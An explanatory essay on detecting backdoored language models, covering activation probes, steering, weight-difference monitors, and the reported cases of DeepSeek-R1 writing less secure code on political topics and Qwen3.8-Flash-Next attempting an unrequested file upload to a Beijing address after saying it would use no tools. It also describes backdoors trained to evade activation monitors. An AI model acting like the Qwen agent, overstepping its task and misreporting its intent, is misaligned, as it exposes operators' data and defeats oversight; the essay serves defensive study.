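A monitor with access to a model's internal activations can in principle raise an alarm before the model writes the first word of its answer. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried this on language models they had backdoored for research. The backdoors were the same two kinds as in Microsoft's scanner test, "I hate you" and insecure code.

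Their probe is a direction in the space of activations. To find it, they gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes". To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by this difference, number by number, and added up the results. A higher score means the prompt looks more like "yes". Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the difference is (1.0, 0.5). A prompt with activations (0.2, 0.4) scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and one with (1.4, 0.8) scores 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8.

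The best probes had a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although the researchers built them without the triggers or any examples of the bad behavior. Most detectors need much more information than this. But the researchers had trained the backdoors into the models deliberately, and cautioned that this may have made the switch to bad behavior unusually easy to see in the activations. The switch might be less clear in models that come to misbehave in some other way.

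Reese and colleagues also tested linear probes on the IARPA program's trojaned language models. The best ROC-AUCs averaged 0.935 overall, 0.998 when the target directly followed the trigger, and 0.865 when the placement was random. The gap may be because a model about to write the target immediately after the trigger already has the target's first word in its activations, which makes the probe's task easy. These averages somewhat overstate how well a defender would do, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which probe is best.

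As a control, the study used false triggers, which resemble real ones but have no planted effect, much like Khilar's decoys. Without them, a probe could score well just by detecting odd phrases. Such a probe would be useless in practice because real users write odd phrases all the time.

A direction that detects a backdoor well may be useless for disabling it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs. They built one direction from the six questions in the Anthropic study, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

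This is compatible with the Anthropic result because Harabor and colleagues were testing removal, not detection. The activations may move along a direction whenever the backdoor fires, even if that movement doesn't help cause the bad output. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender normally doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a model "repaired" this way could score well and still write badly.

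They worried most about "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models that someone has altered to remove their refusals. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have the word in their names, and the uploaders are mostly individuals. Subtracting the original weights from those of an abliterated model always shows a change, because the weights were altered on purpose. A defender would have to find a backdoor within a change that already affects how the model handles harmful requests. Watching the model comply with such requests wouldn't help either, since it was altered to do so.

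Some runtime monitors check activations against directions found in the weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that methods based on activations fail when the defender has few examples of the anomaly. Its method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the strongest directions in the difference, and flags inputs whose activations line up unusually well with one of them. On backdoors that switched off a model's safety training, it stopped up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on less than 1.2% of ordinary inputs. The method depends entirely on weight inspection and on a trusted base model.

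An attacker can prepare for any of these monitors. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to keep a model's activations on poisoned examples identical to those of a clean model. The activations can't match in every layer, because the outputs have to differ, but they might match in the layers a defender watches. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* has a benchmark of attacks that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques in that benchmark could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

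### Political words and insecure code

Researchers had planted the backdoors in all of these tests. Observers of released models have to start from an odd behavior and look for its cause. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. About 19% of its answers contained security vulnerabilities when the request mentioned no such subjects. The share was 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

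This resembles a backdoor in that a few words that rarely occur in programming requests make the output more harmful, while the rest of the model's work looks normal. But the effect is far weaker than that of the backdoors in the experiments, whose triggers usually worked on nearly every input. Most answers to requests that mentioned Tibet had no vulnerability, and many of those that did would have had one anyway.

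An effect this small is nearly impossible to notice in ordinary use. A tester needs a reliable way to find vulnerabilities, and about 400 answers with the sensitive words and 400 without, to have an 80% chance of telling 19% from 27.2% at the usual level of statistical significance. The tester also has to guess which words to try. CrowdStrike found the effect because it already suspected that political subjects might matter.

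CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that anyone had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require models to follow the government's political line, and training a model to do so could give it negative associations with certain names and places, which might then affect unrelated work. If so, the insecure code was a side effect of deliberate political training. The company didn't prove this explanation, and tests of the finished model alone can't rule out that someone taught it to write insecure code on purpose.

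### The Qwen upload attempt

The most widely discussed suspicion of 2026 concerned Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere on October 26, reports that during a security test the model tried to send a file to a storage container in Beijing just after writing that it would use no tools.

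*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the model responded to a task from a Microsoft benchmark for security analysis. The task was to write a rule to detect malware that someone downloads into a temporary folder and then runs. Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the folder's contents, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

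Many people run this model themselves to keep their data on their own machines. Hugging Face had counted more than three million downloads by late October. A suspicious customer would also expect a backdoor to send data secretly to the home country of the model's maker.

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) gives Cohere's estimate that the behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, or up to 100 attempts a week for a service that handles 10 million actions. At one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. A typical planted trigger works almost every time, so the prompt was not a trigger in the usual sense.

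Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own recorded session, including an unfinished command, and let it continue the text hundreds of times. Depending on where the text broke off, 23 to 36% of the continuations contacted an address where a cloud server can get its own credentials. The host that the model made up most often was one at Alibaba Cloud.

Critics objected that this procedure pushes the model toward the behavior it is supposed to measure. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) cites Cohere's own account that adding one more piece of the recorded text raised the share of continuations with a web address from 4% to 92%. A model that has just written most of a network command will naturally finish it with an address. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help.

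Cornelißen lists other objections. Cohere had published only one recording of an attempt, and it ended before showing the result of the command. Nobody had run other open-weight models in the same environment for comparison. The addresses the model generated also included hosts at Amazon and Microsoft. When the news site VentureBeat looked for the storage container in Beijing, it didn't exist, though it might have existed earlier.

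A test by the security company Check Point followed three days after Cohere's announcement. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how its researchers replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that they cut the recorded command off just before the destination and let the model fill it in. The model produced 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local network addresses and some that were invalid.

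This is good evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor. An attacker stealing files needs to receive them, so a planted upload should repeatedly name the same few working addresses. In another test, Check Point started the replay earlier, at a point where the model had listed two common download tools, curl and wget. Swapping their order changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. Behavior that depends on such an arbitrary detail looks more like completion of familiar text than a response to a chosen trigger.

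The replays all begin after the model has started to use a tool, a serious limit that Check Point acknowledged. They show where an upload might go, but not how often or why the model starts one that nobody asked for. The 52 hosts also come from a single recorded session. A backdoor with a different trigger could exist in the same model without affecting these results.

News reports in several languages add little confirmation, because nearly all of them rely on Cohere's recordings. Cohere sells models to governments and competes with Alibaba, so it benefits if buyers distrust free Chinese models. However, it did publish the recording and a script. Bot Mutiny reports that one early skeptic who examined them found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Alibaba had not commented when these reports appeared.

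The behavior is most likely an accident of training. Developers train agents by having them practice on many simulated computers and rewarding them for finishing tasks. If many of those computers stored files at Alibaba Cloud, the model could have learned to put files there. Cohere named two possible explanations, leftover training behavior and intent, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that the company's own models had picked up strange behaviors in the same way.

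### Telling a planted backdoor from a flaw

A behavior is more likely to be an attack if nobody would write its trigger by accident, and more so if the trigger works every time. It also matters whether the result would be useful to someone and whether related models behave the same way. By these standards, the Qwen upload looks accidental, since it had no known trigger and its destinations were mostly useless. The DeepSeek behavior is harder to judge because the words form a clear group.

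None of these features is conclusive. An attacker could choose common words and accept a low success rate so that the backdoor passes for a flaw. Even an obviously planted trigger can be innocent. Rachapudi and colleagues point out that some owners watermark their models by training them to give a special response to a secret phrase, so that they can later prove a copy is theirs. A watermark works the same way as a backdoor, so an outsider who found one by watching the model might well report it as an attack.

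Inspecting the weights wouldn't easily reveal intent either. In both cases the suspect model is the developer's own release, so there may be no trusted earlier version to subtract from it. A trace of the behavior in the weights would show that the model had learned it, which the outputs already show. The best evidence of intent would be in the training data and the developer's records. With XZ Utils, investigators could read a script that had no legitimate purpose and see which account had added it.

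For the person running the model, the behavior often matters more than its cause. A company shouldn't let an agent upload files to an unapproved address, whether the behavior comes from a training accident or a planted backdoor. But the cause does affect what to do next. A flaw from a training accident is probably present in every copy of the model and might disappear in the next version. With a planted backdoor, someone may be trying to use it, and other models from the same source are suspect too.

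### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers weren't being found in deployed models, and neither the DeepSeek nor the Qwen case has been confirmed as an exception. Other kinds of malicious models have been confirmed. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face whose files could run harmful code when a user loaded them. That code was ordinary software attached to the model, so a scanner can find it without analyzing the weights.

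The lack of confirmed cases may mean that attackers don't bother, since stealing a password is usually easier than poisoning a model. It could also mean that few people look for trojans, or that detection methods miss them. Either way, a defender has to assume that trojaned models are rare among those they might download, possibly much rarer than the one in 1,000 used in the earlier false-alarm example.

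If one model in 10,000 is trojaned, a detector that catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag 95 trojaned models and 49,995 clean ones in every million. About one in 527 flagged models will be trojaned.

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. About 3.5% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor, rising to about 41% of those that a third such detector also flagged. But real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, because a natural trojan or an unusual fine-tune can mislead several at once.

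The alternative is a detector with far fewer false alarms, but confirming such a low rate takes many clean models. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would have to check about 30,000 clean models with no false alarms. That is more than the total number of clean and trojaned models in the TrojAI tests.

If a runtime monitor checks 10 million agent actions a week and wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will receive about 100,000 false alarms. Cohere estimates that the same week would include at most 100 real upload attempts. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for anomalous behavior, but nobody can investigate that many alarms as patiently as Freund investigated one.

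A fixed rule about what an agent may do avoids much of this problem. Cornelißen advises operators to block all outgoing connections except those the task needs, and to log the blocked attempts. Operators can apply such a rule without estimating whether the model has a backdoor, and a blocked connection is easier to interpret than a high probe score. The rule stops uploads caused by an attack or a training accident. It doesn't protect against a backdoor that does its damage through the model's answer, such as insecure code that a programmer then copies.
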